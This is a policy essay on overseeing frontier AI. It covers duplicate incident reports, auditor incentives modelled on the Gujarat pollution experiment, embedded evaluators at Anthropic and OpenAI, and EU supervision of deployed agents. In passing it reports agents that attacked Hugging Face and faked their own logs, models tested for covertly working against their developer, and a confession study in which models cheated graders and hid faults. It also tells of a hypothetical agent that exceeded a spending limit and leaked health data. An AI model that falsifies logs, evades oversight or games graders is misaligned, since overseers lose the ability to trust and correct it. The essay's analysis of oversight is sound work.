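Overlapping inspectorates can worsen over-reporting in two ways. They receive copies of the same report, and they can give a developer more reason to send it. If three states can each fine a developer for not reporting, and the extra copies cost almost nothing, the total fine in Takáts's formula triples. A developer that would have reported any event with at least a 6% chance of being serious would now report any event with at least a 2% chance. American banks complained of a similar problem after a prosecutor in Mississippi brought a case against AmSouth Bank, because they already feared penalties from several federal bodies. People in the industry say the case led the government to centralise such prosecutions.

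Sending the same reports to several inspectorates wastes the most effort when the inspectorates have good triage. Suppose five inspectorates each receive all 3,068 reports from the earlier example and each can investigate 40. If they choose at random, they will rarely pick the same report. But if they all use the same triage method and investigate the reports that look most serious, they will pick the same 40. With the triage in the fourth row of the table, they would then find about 15 serious events between them, compared with about 75 if they divided the reports. These figures assume that the top 40 contain the same share of serious events as the other reports kept.

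Duplicate reports can also mislead officials who judge an event's importance by the number of reports about it. Cooley notes that under the Illinois act alone, two offices receive each report of a critical safety incident. So an event that falls under several laws may appear in a pooled database five or six times, while a more dangerous event that falls under only one law appears once.

Dutch financial data show that even a single inspectorate can miscount. If a criminal defrauds a victim through 100 transfers, one bank may send a single report and another may send 100. Reports from leasing companies rose from 87 in 2024 to 389 in 2025, mainly because one company reported a fraud involving more than 350 transactions. FIU-the Netherlands also notes that if someone buys €100,000 of cryptocurrency and then spends it, the same money can appear in the statistics as €200,000.

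AI incidents will raise the same difficulty. Officials could record the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, as one incident or as 700. Either figure could be useful, but a total that mixes the two methods would be meaningless. Inspectorates need a common rule, such as counting all actions from the same test or deployment as one event and recording the number of agents separately.

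They should then link every report to the event it describes, but keep each report as separate evidence. If the developer's account contradicts the victim's, that may be the best reason to investigate.

Without such a rule, the public could mistake multiple reports of the same incidents for an alarming rise in incidents. Suppose developers have 20 reportable incidents in each of 2026 and 2028. Only California's reporting duty applies in 2026, but New York's and Illinois's also apply in 2028. Even if developers report each incident only once to each state, the number of reports would rise from 20 to 60, although AI had become no more dangerous.

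## How do pay, targets and access shape what inspectors report?

Inspectors, like developers, have something to lose by reporting problems. They may lose a client by reporting a serious fault, miss a target by spending a month on it, or lose access to the company's next model. Some of the strongest evidence on how much these incentives affect reports comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in western India.

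### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollution in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the state regulator. On paper, the scheme had strong safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose the certificate for a false report.

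Regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At that price, auditors probably skipped many measurements and filled in the numbers anyway.

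Together with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They picked 233 plants at random for a new system, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
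3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks took place, but not which readings they would cover.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

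The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found that auditors there had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because much lower ones would have looked suspicious.

Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a fall of about 80%. The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. These plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties, which can include cutting off electricity, for plants far over the limit.

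Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they found that the same firms reported more truthfully under the new system's terms. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although weaker evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an assigned auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe, and an auditor known for leniency would still attract more customers if auditors weren't assigned. Two years may also be too short for plants and auditors to find new ways of colluding.

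### Which changes could AI audits copy?

The central fund would be the easiest part to copy. A government could charge frontier developers a levy, much as Illinois will charge large developers to fund its registration scheme, and use the money to pay auditors at rates fixed in advance. The rates would have to be high enough to attract people whom developers also want to hire. Otherwise auditors would do less of the work to save money, as Gujarat's did.

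Random assignment is harder for AI audits. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, whereas CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small evaluators, most of them non-profits. A random draw could also assign an expert on biological weapons to judge a test of hacking skill. But the draw is mainly meant to stop the company from choosing its auditor, and a public body could do that by appointing one from a short list for each type of risk. If the appointment lasted several years, the developer couldn't dismiss the auditor after a bad report. Federal bills that would license private auditors could include such a rule.

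Back-checks need a second group of competent people with no reason to protect the auditors. Gujarat used colleges that were not allowed to compete for the same audits. The American and British government institutes could do this for AI, but they would have to sample differently. If an AI auditor completed only four audits a year, and each had a 20% chance of a back-check, there would be a 41% chance that none was checked. Repeating a random fifth of the tests within every audit would be better, because an auditor who had faked five tests would then face a 67% chance that the checkers repeated at least one. The developer would also have to keep an unaltered copy of the model for the checkers, since a later version might behave differently.

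The accuracy bonus is the hardest change to copy because there is no way to check an estimate of the chance that a model will escape its developer's control, as a second sample of waste water can check a pollution reading. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings. A bonus for agreeing with another evaluator would encourage both to use the same methods, making them more likely to miss the same flaws. An overseer could instead pay evaluators a bonus for finding deliberately planted flaws and a flat fee for the rest of their work.

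Even a perfect copy of the Gujarat system would need someone to act on the reports. The plants there cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to punish them otherwise. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations inside AI companies may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

### What targets do to inspectors

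Paying for accuracy worked in Gujarat because the regulator could measure most of what it wanted from auditors. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some of a job, paying for the measured part draws effort away from the rest.

Suppose an AI inspector is content to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how the hours are divided. The inspector spends some of them on standard tests, which a manager can count, and the rest following up odd results, which the manager can't count. On a flat salary, the inspector divides the week as the manager asks. If the manager adds even a small bonus for each completed test, the inspector earns most by spending all 40 hours on tests. In this extreme case, it is best to pay no bonus if the follow-up work is essential. An inspector who enjoys variety would move only some hours to tests, but would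 move more for a bigger bonus. Besides flat pay, Holmström and Milgrom suggested giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

People can also meet a target by changing the record. In 2014 the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales compared the crimes that victims had reported with those the police had recorded. It estimated that the police had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year, including 26% of sexual offences and 33% of violent offences. Officers whose superiors wanted lower crime figures had a reason to omit crimes or record them as less serious ones, and a constable, James Patrick, had told Parliament in 2013 that such practices were part of police culture. The inspectorate also found poor supervision and poor knowledge of the recording rules, so targets explain only part of the shortfall.

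The remedy resembled Gujarat's back-checks. The inspectorate returned to the police forces and again compared victims' reports with police records. Within a decade, its estimate of the share of crimes recorded had risen from 81% to more than 90%. Recorded violence rose steeply in those years, partly because the police were recording it properly. If an AI inspectorate improves its work, its count of violations could also rise, and politicians could mistake the increase for a failure.

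An inspectorate judged by how many evaluations it completes would have a reason to do quick ones. As an invented example, suppose one in ten models is dangerous and a team has 48 working weeks a year.

| Type of evaluation | Time needed | Dangerous models caught | Evaluations a year | Dangerous models found a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 week | 10% | 48 | 0.48 |
| Thorough | 4 weeks | 60% | 12 | 0.72 |

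The quick team is four times as productive as the thorough team when measured against the target, yet it finds a third fewer dangerous models. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how much danger it has uncovered. But quick tests can be the right choice. If they caught 20% of dangerous models instead of 10%, the quick team would find more of them than the thorough team.

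Counting violations creates a different bias, towards those that are common and easy to prove. Suppose an inspector could spend a month either documenting ten late filings or pursuing a suspicion that has a 30% chance of exposing a hidden safety failure. The filings would add ten to the count, while pursuing the suspicion would add an average of 0.3. An inspectorate that deterred violations would also find fewer of them, so it would look idle even though it was succeeding. Weighting violations by severity would help, but only if someone other than the inspectors rated the severity, since inspectors could inflate the ratings much as police officers played down crimes.

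Managers still need a way to notice idle or incompetent inspectors. Planted flaws would help here too, and managers can also ask outsiders to reopen a random sample of closed cases, including those where the inspector found nothing. The numbers of evaluations and violations can remain public as a description of the work, as long as nobody's pay or promotion depends on them.

### Embedded evaluators in autumn 2026

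Private evaluators inside AI companies have few numerical targets, but they depend on the companies for access. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators in and give them the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. The companies and the evaluators then had to settle what the evaluators could see and publish.

The evaluators set out their terms on 18 September in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 researchers had signed it by mid-October, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for the same access as a company's own highly privileged staff, private conversations with employees, and direct contact with the board. They wanted each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them reveal where they disagreed. Companies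 could redact reports only temporarily and for narrow reasons, such as security and customers' privacy. The signatories also asked for protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced three tiers of access, Reuters reported.

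| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| 3 | Like an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Six METR employees now have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal systems as its own risk assessors. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its own practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can object to these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and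 its own.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares these evaluators with the government examiners who work inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public supervisor that a bank can't ask to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on announcements quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, and on Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

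| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff whom assessors may speak to and can withhold some information |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error | One training run; a wider study of monitoring is still under discussion |
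| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; only approved models, documents and researchers; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings |

OpenAI says the assessors can use some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is far more access than most outsiders have had at a frontier developer, but less than Altman promised. Mother Jones noted that in many cases OpenAI can also approve the individual members of an assessor's team.

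The choice of topics may matter as much as the depth of access. Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had also asked to study internal incidents. In the week of the announcement, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The public would learn little about the other 79 incidents from an honest report on one training run.

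Too little time can weaken a report even when the evaluators are free to write what they like. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach, but made three visits over six days. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

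Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reported that OpenAI disputed Balesni's account of a climate of fear among its staff. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an engineer who has heard about them may say less to an evaluator, especially if a manager arranged the meeting.

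### Who controls what evaluators publish?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publication, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. By 8 October, according to one of these people, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

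Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it has made major redactions.

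The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, so developers and inspectors can disagree about whether to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that this evidence had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

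Open redaction is much better than secret redaction because readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust, though they still can't check them. A government could reduce this problem by letting a second inspectorate with a duty of confidentiality, such as the EU's AI Office, read the full report and state publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions.

At OpenAI, Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also means Apollo can't publish an employee's account that contradicts management's unless management confirms it or there is other evidence.

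An evaluator may also soften a report without being paid or told to, because it wants to keep its access. Suppose an evaluator cares only about public safety and expects its future visits to a developer to prevent harm worth 50 points on some scale. Including a damaging passage in its report would prevent harm worth 3 points, but would raise the chance that the developer never invites it back by 10 percentage points. That added risk amounts to an expected loss of 5 points, which outweighs the gain of 3, so the evaluator leaves the passage out in the honest belief that this is best for the public.

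METR and Redwood Research said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face breach. They said they had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but that apart from redactions they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. A legal right of access would remove most of that pressure, because the evaluator could return whether or not the developer liked its last report.

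### Rules on financial independence

Illinois will require yearly audits in which neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The rule seems to exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear how it would apply to one that sells the developer other services.

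The evaluators' open letter is stricter. Its signatories want to exclude organisations that AI companies own, govern or do other significant business with, and they oppose any payment that depends on the findings. Anthropic's standard rules out evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

These rules could lead to different decisions about Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. That looks like significant business under the letter, but Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it could argue that it doesn't depend on Anthropic. It is uncertain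 whether Illinois would count the commitment as a financial interest. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, has said that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, but his staff would be judging their parent company's partner in the safeguards project.

OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with any developer that might buy it.

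Auditors in Gujarat wanted factories to hire them again the next year, so a ban on holding financial interests in those factories wouldn't have stopped the false readings. Auditors in Illinois will have a similar incentive if the developer can choose its auditor, pay the fee and decide whether to renew the contract. The state could keep its current ban on financial interests and add two of Gujarat's changes, by appointing the auditor and paying it from a common fund.

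METR relies on donors, including philanthropic organisations and the British institute, rather than company fees. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Donor funding gives it more freedom than a firm that depends on developers' fees. But donors can change their priorities, so it would be risky to rely on gifts to fund a compulsory yearly audit of every large developer.

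### Should an evaluator work at only one developer?

According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The concern is reasonable, because an evaluator who learns an efficient way to train a model at Anthropic might reveal it at OpenAI without meaning to. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies. A developer might show more to evaluators who had agreed to work nowhere else.

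But a ban would make developers harder to compare. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the most capable internal models of several developers. It wrote a private report for each developer, let each approve which of its confidential information could be disclosed, and then published a joint report. If every company had a different evaluator, no evaluator could study several developers from the inside. If one evaluator then rated developer A's risk at 3 out of 10 and another rated developer B's at 5, B might be more dangerous, or its evaluator might be stricter.

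A ban would also reduce the number of inspections. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if the ban applied to whole organisations, METR would have to leave one of them. With so few competent evaluators, some developers might have only one, and others none. An evaluator with a single developer also has more to lose by offending it. If METR could work at five companies and one shut it out, it would still have four, but under an exclusive arrangement it would have no company to inspect until another let it in.

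A narrower rule could protect most of the secrets by barring individuals from working inside two developers at once, or inside another for some months after leaving one, while letting their organisation send different people to each. METR already keeps its team at Anthropic separate from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. Complete separation would also prevent comparison between developers, so each team should be able to share standard test scores and risk ratings, but not technical secrets. Evaluators from different organisations could also rate one developer together each year, to show how much of the difference between their ratings comes from the evaluators.

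## What changes when the thing inspected is a deployed agent?

An evaluator embedded at a developer can find most of the evidence inside that company, but evidence about a deployed agent is split among several companies that answer to different authorities and are often in different countries.

Cesta, a company in Madrid, sells a shopping agent built on an American developer's model. The agent reads customers' email and pays with their bank cards. Lena, a customer in Munich, asks it to buy a pram for less than €400. It finds a hospital appointment in her email and sends her due date to several shops to get a discount. It then orders a pram from a German shop for €380. When the shop is slow to confirm, the agent orders another from a Spanish shop for €690. Lena has paid €1,070 for two prams, and several shops now hold sensitive information about her health.

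The model may have misunderstood her request, Cesta may have given the agent too much freedom, or the German shop's software may have failed to send a confirmation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failure can also arise from how such parts interact, even if every company made reasonable choices.

### Which authority could act?

| Part of the case | Who could act | What they could learn | What they would still lack |
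|---|---|---|---|
| The model | EU AI Office | The developer's tests, documents and the model itself | Lena's request and the permissions Cesta gave the agent |
| The agent | Market surveillance authorities in Spain and Germany | Cesta's design and how the agent behaves in trials | Much of what the developer knows about the model |
| The payments | Financial supervisors in both countries | Amounts, shops and identity checks | What Lena had asked the agent to buy |
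| The personal data | Data protection authorities, with Spain's in the lead | What the agent read and sent | Whether the same fault caused the second order |
| The consumer harm | Consumer authorities and courts in both countries | Contracts, complaints and refunds | Whether other agents built on the model have the fault |

Lena's strongest case concerns her data. Reed and colleagues conclude that a company that chooses to use an agent to process personal data can't blame the agent for the result. Regulators have already rejected that excuse. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority dismissed the argument.

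The payments might look normal to Lena's bank. EU law generally makes banks refund payments a customer didn't authorise, but Lena did authorise the agent to buy a pram, and the bank has no record of her €400 limit. British officials have noticed the same problem. The Mills Review, a 2026 report for the Financial Conduct Authority, said consumers and their regulators must be able to find out which actions an agent took, who authorised them and what resulted.

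National consumer authorities in the EU can ask each other for help, but only with practices that harm consumers collectively. Lena would normally have to take her own loss to a court or a complaints body. She may not bother, because EU law lets people return most online purchases within 14 days, and she could get most of her money back that way. The agent could then go on making the same mistake with other customers without any authority hearing about it.

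An authority can also reach the limit of its powers partway through a case. Ofcom, the British regulator, investigated whether the social network X had dealt properly with the risk that users would see illegal AI-generated images. According to Reed and colleagues, Ofcom's powers did not cover the creation of such images by the standalone version of Grok, an AI service also available within X.

### How the EU AI Act divides the case

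Because Cesta built its agent on another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model's developer and national authorities supervise Cesta. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how supervision is divided in July 2026. The AI Office already had powers over systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The amendment made those powers exclusive and extended them to systems whose provider is in the same corporate group as the model's developer.

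| Arrangement | Who supervises the agent's maker? | Who supervises the company that runs it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer makes the model, and Cesta makes and runs the agent | National authorities | National authorities |
| The developer makes both, and Cesta runs the agent | AI Office | National authorities |
| The developer makes both and runs the agent itself | AI Office | AI Office |
| The agent is part of a very large online platform | AI Office | AI Office, if the maker or its group runs it |

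As an exception, national authorities supervise some systems even if one company made everything. These include systems in critical infrastructure, the courts and regulated products such as toys. Financial supervisors similarly keep oversight of high-risk systems that banks provide for their own financial services.

Which authority supervises an agent therefore depends on who owns, makes and runs it. If the American developer bought Cesta, responsibility would pass to the AI Office even though the agent hadn't changed. If the developer made the agent and Cesta only ran it, the AI Office would examine its design and national authorities would examine its use, so neither would be responsible for the whole case.

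Under the amended act, a national authority with good reason to suspect a breach can ask the AI Office for help with a system that only the office may supervise. The authority sends the request through its country's single point of contact, and the office must reply within four months, stating that it intends to act or explaining why it won't. That is slow for an agent that is still spending money. A fault that affected 50 customers a day, for example, would affect about 6,000 by the deadline.

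In Lena's case, the national authorities already supervise Cesta, but they may need information about the model. The amendments kept the AI Office's duty to supply such information within 30 days, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, but the duty applies only to high-risk systems.

Cesta's agent probably isn't high-risk. The act's list of high-risk purposes includes employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing (Skadden, *AI Act Update*, 2026), and buying a pram is none of these. If the agent also judged whether customers could afford to pay in instalments, it could become high-risk, and Cesta would then have to meet the stricter duties from December 2027. Whether a use is high-risk is often unclear. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a study of 106 uses of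 AI in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40%. It also describes draft guidelines under which a company can't escape the high-risk rules merely by disclaiming a use that its general-purpose system makes feasible and foreseeable.

Some duties apply to every agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents aren't a separate legal category, so the rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models both apply to them. These rules include bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Since August 2026, providers have also had to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI. But Cesta could follow all these rules and still sell an agent that buys two prams.

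The national authorities could still acquire samples of a product and test them, which for an agent could mean opening accounts and giving it shopping tasks. If the agent bought duplicates in 12 of 200 trials, whenever a shop was slow to confirm, the authority would have good evidence of a fault without knowing how the developer had trained the model.

Sharing what an authority finds is harder. The AI Office may use the information it collects under its new powers over AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a data protection authority investigating the same misuse might have to gather the evidence again. The amended act partly addresses this by letting bodies that protect fundamental rights request documentation from the market surveillance authority, which should respond without undue delay.

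### Could every authority leave the case to another?

The legal scholar William Buzbee argued in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003) that regulators who share responsibility for a problem may neglect it, for a reason similar to why herders tend to overgraze a shared pasture. Each herder gains from adding an animal but bears only part of the damage. A regulator that acts pays for the work and faces the industry's opposition, but others may share the credit. If it does nothing, it can say that the problem belonged to someone else. Citizens don't know whom to press for action, so no regulator feels much pressure. One of Buzbee's examples was urban sprawl, which many levels of government influence but none fully controls.

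An invented example shows how this could happen with agents. Suppose a full investigation of Cesta would cost €300,000, and each of five authorities thinks solving its own part of the problem is worth €100,000. The investigation would be worth €500,000 in total, but no authority would start it alone. If all five shared the cost, each would pay €60,000 and gain €40,000. Even then, each would do better if the other four went ahead without it, so the authorities need a firm agreement and a leader. It would also help to recover the cost from the company, which the AI Office can do when it finds that a system under its exclusive supervision has broken the rules.

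The argument fits some features of agents well. Each customer may lose too little to complain, and a complaint about a payment may never reach the authority that could test the agent. There are also many authorities. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* lists a further 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights. The market surveillance authorities include the Greek recycling agency, although each authority can act only within its own remit.

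But data protection authorities have acted, which counts against a general claim that nobody will. Italy's authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, and the French, British, Italian and Greek authorities took action against Clearview AI, which had collected billions of facial images. These authorities had a clear remit and the power to impose penalties. Ofcom's difficulty with Grok doesn't fit Buzbee's argument either, because Ofcom did investigate and stopped where its powers ended. Legislators can fix a gap like that by extending the regulator's powers, but giving every authority more power would do little when each is waiting for another to act.

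The argument therefore seems to fit agents best where no authority is clearly responsible for the harm, as with Lena's unwanted second pram. Protecting her data, by contrast, is clearly one authority's job. Counting the complaints that authorities passed on without anyone opening a case would test this idea, but the authorities would have to recognise when several complaints concern the same event.

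### Connecting the records

Lena's bank, the two shops, Cesta and the developer each have records of part of what happened, under different names and reference numbers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes three ways to make agents easier to follow: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

Each order and payment could carry an identifier that names the agent's version, its underlying model and the company responsible for it. An investigator could then match the bank's records to Cesta's within minutes. Current law doesn't guarantee that an order sent to a shop's software will even be labelled as coming from an agent. According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI doesn't cover an agent that talks only to another machine.

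A permanent identifier would also let shops track Lena across purchases. Cesta could avoid this by using a new number for every task and keeping a list of which customer each number belongs to. An authority could ask for the relevant entry for a case. A digital signature would make an identifier hard to forge, but criminals could run agents without identifiers. Shops and banks would therefore need stricter limits for unidentified buyers.

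Logs matter more for agents than for most products, because an agent may act differently when an investigator gives it the same task again. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask for activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used. In the pram case, the log should show Lena's request, the emails the agent opened, what it sent to each shop, and the missing confirmation. A separate program should write the log, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their own logs.

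Data protection law requires companies such as Cesta to be able to show that they complied, which is a reason to keep records, but it also requires them to keep no more personal data than they need. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, and the AI Office can order a company to preserve data about any agent under the Office's exclusive supervision. Cesta's agent is neither high-risk nor under the Office's exclusive supervision.

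Companies may also prefer not to keep detailed records. Reed and colleagues warn that with good monitoring, a company can no longer claim it didn't know about a problem. Monitoring required by one regulator can produce evidence that the company broke several other laws. A duty to keep logs should therefore specify what they must contain.

Storing six months of logs would cost Cesta less than $1,000 a month if its agent carried out a million tasks a day and each log took 200 kilobytes. The logs would fill about 36 terabytes, and cloud storage typically costs $23 per terabyte a month. Protecting the logs would cost more, since a complete copy of everything the agent read would repeat the intrusion that Lena suffered and attract thieves. Cesta could record which email the agent opened without copying its contents. It could also give an outsider a digital fingerprint of the logs each day. The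 outsider couldn't read the logs but could later tell whether anyone had altered them.

A common incident number would link the complaints. The first authority or company to hear from Lena would issue the number, and she would quote it to the others. Her bank's report of a disputed payment and the data protection authority's file would then carry the same number, so they could be matched even if neither body could send the other its evidence. The number should contain no personal information.

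The records still won't explain much unless someone is responsible for obtaining the missing parts. Nannini and Smith (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that an agent's provider should begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects. An inventory for Cesta's agent would have shown that it could send information from a customer's email to shops, and Cesta might have noticed this and prevented it before Lena used the agent.

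Contracts could require suppliers to help. Under British financial rules, firms that outsource important work must already ensure that their suppliers disclose relevant problems, cooperate with the regulator and give it access to data and premises. Cesta could demand similar terms from the developer, but a small company has little bargaining power with a large one. The EU act requires written agreements between providers and their suppliers only for high-risk systems, so it doesn't require them for most shopping agents.

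Agents also choose some of their suppliers while they work. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that a web service may not know that an agent has made it part of a high-risk system, so a written agreement with every service is unrealistic. He also warns that suppliers may withdraw from high-risk uses if their duties are uncertain or excessive, which would deprive customers of valuable services such as medical AI. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series that included his paper, and both would gain from lighter duties. Still, the concern is reasonable for a weather website that an agent consults.

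The simplest solution would be to make the company that sells the agent initially responsible for the whole supply chain. Cesta would receive Lena's complaint, preserve the evidence and identify every supplier. The developer would have to answer an authority's questions about its model, whether or not the agent was high-risk. Cesta wouldn't necessarily pay for a fault it couldn't know about or control, because an authority or court could still assign final responsibility to someone else. To keep the cost down, legislators could limit these duties to agents that spend money, read private messages or change other people's systems.

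### Can an agent report on itself?

An investigator could also ask the agent why it bought two prams. It would probably give a plausible answer, but Reed and colleagues stress that a model's explanation of its reasoning need not have any connection with the truth. The agent might say that it bought the second pram as a precaution, whether or not caution played any part in the decision.

OpenAI has tried to train models to give more honest accounts. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in three stages:

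1. The model completes a task and receives a reward for its answer.
2. It then writes a confession, which says whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short.
3. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and this reward doesn't change the reward for the answer.

A model that has cheated on a task is therefore not penalized for admitting it, much as a pilot can report to NASA without giving evidence to the regulator. The method assumes that honesty is the "path of least resistance", meaning that admitting a fault is easier for the model than inventing a convincing cover story.

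The researchers tested the model in situations designed to make it state falsehoods, disobey instructions, scheme or try to cheat the grader. On average, it misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. It often admitted faults it had left out of its main answer, though training improved the honesty of its confessions only modestly.

The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of its faults that the model hid depends on how often it misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, it hid 22% of its faults, and if it misbehaved in only 10%, it hid 44%. An inspectorate should therefore ask how often a model confesses when it has done something wrong, and how often it confesses when it hasn't.

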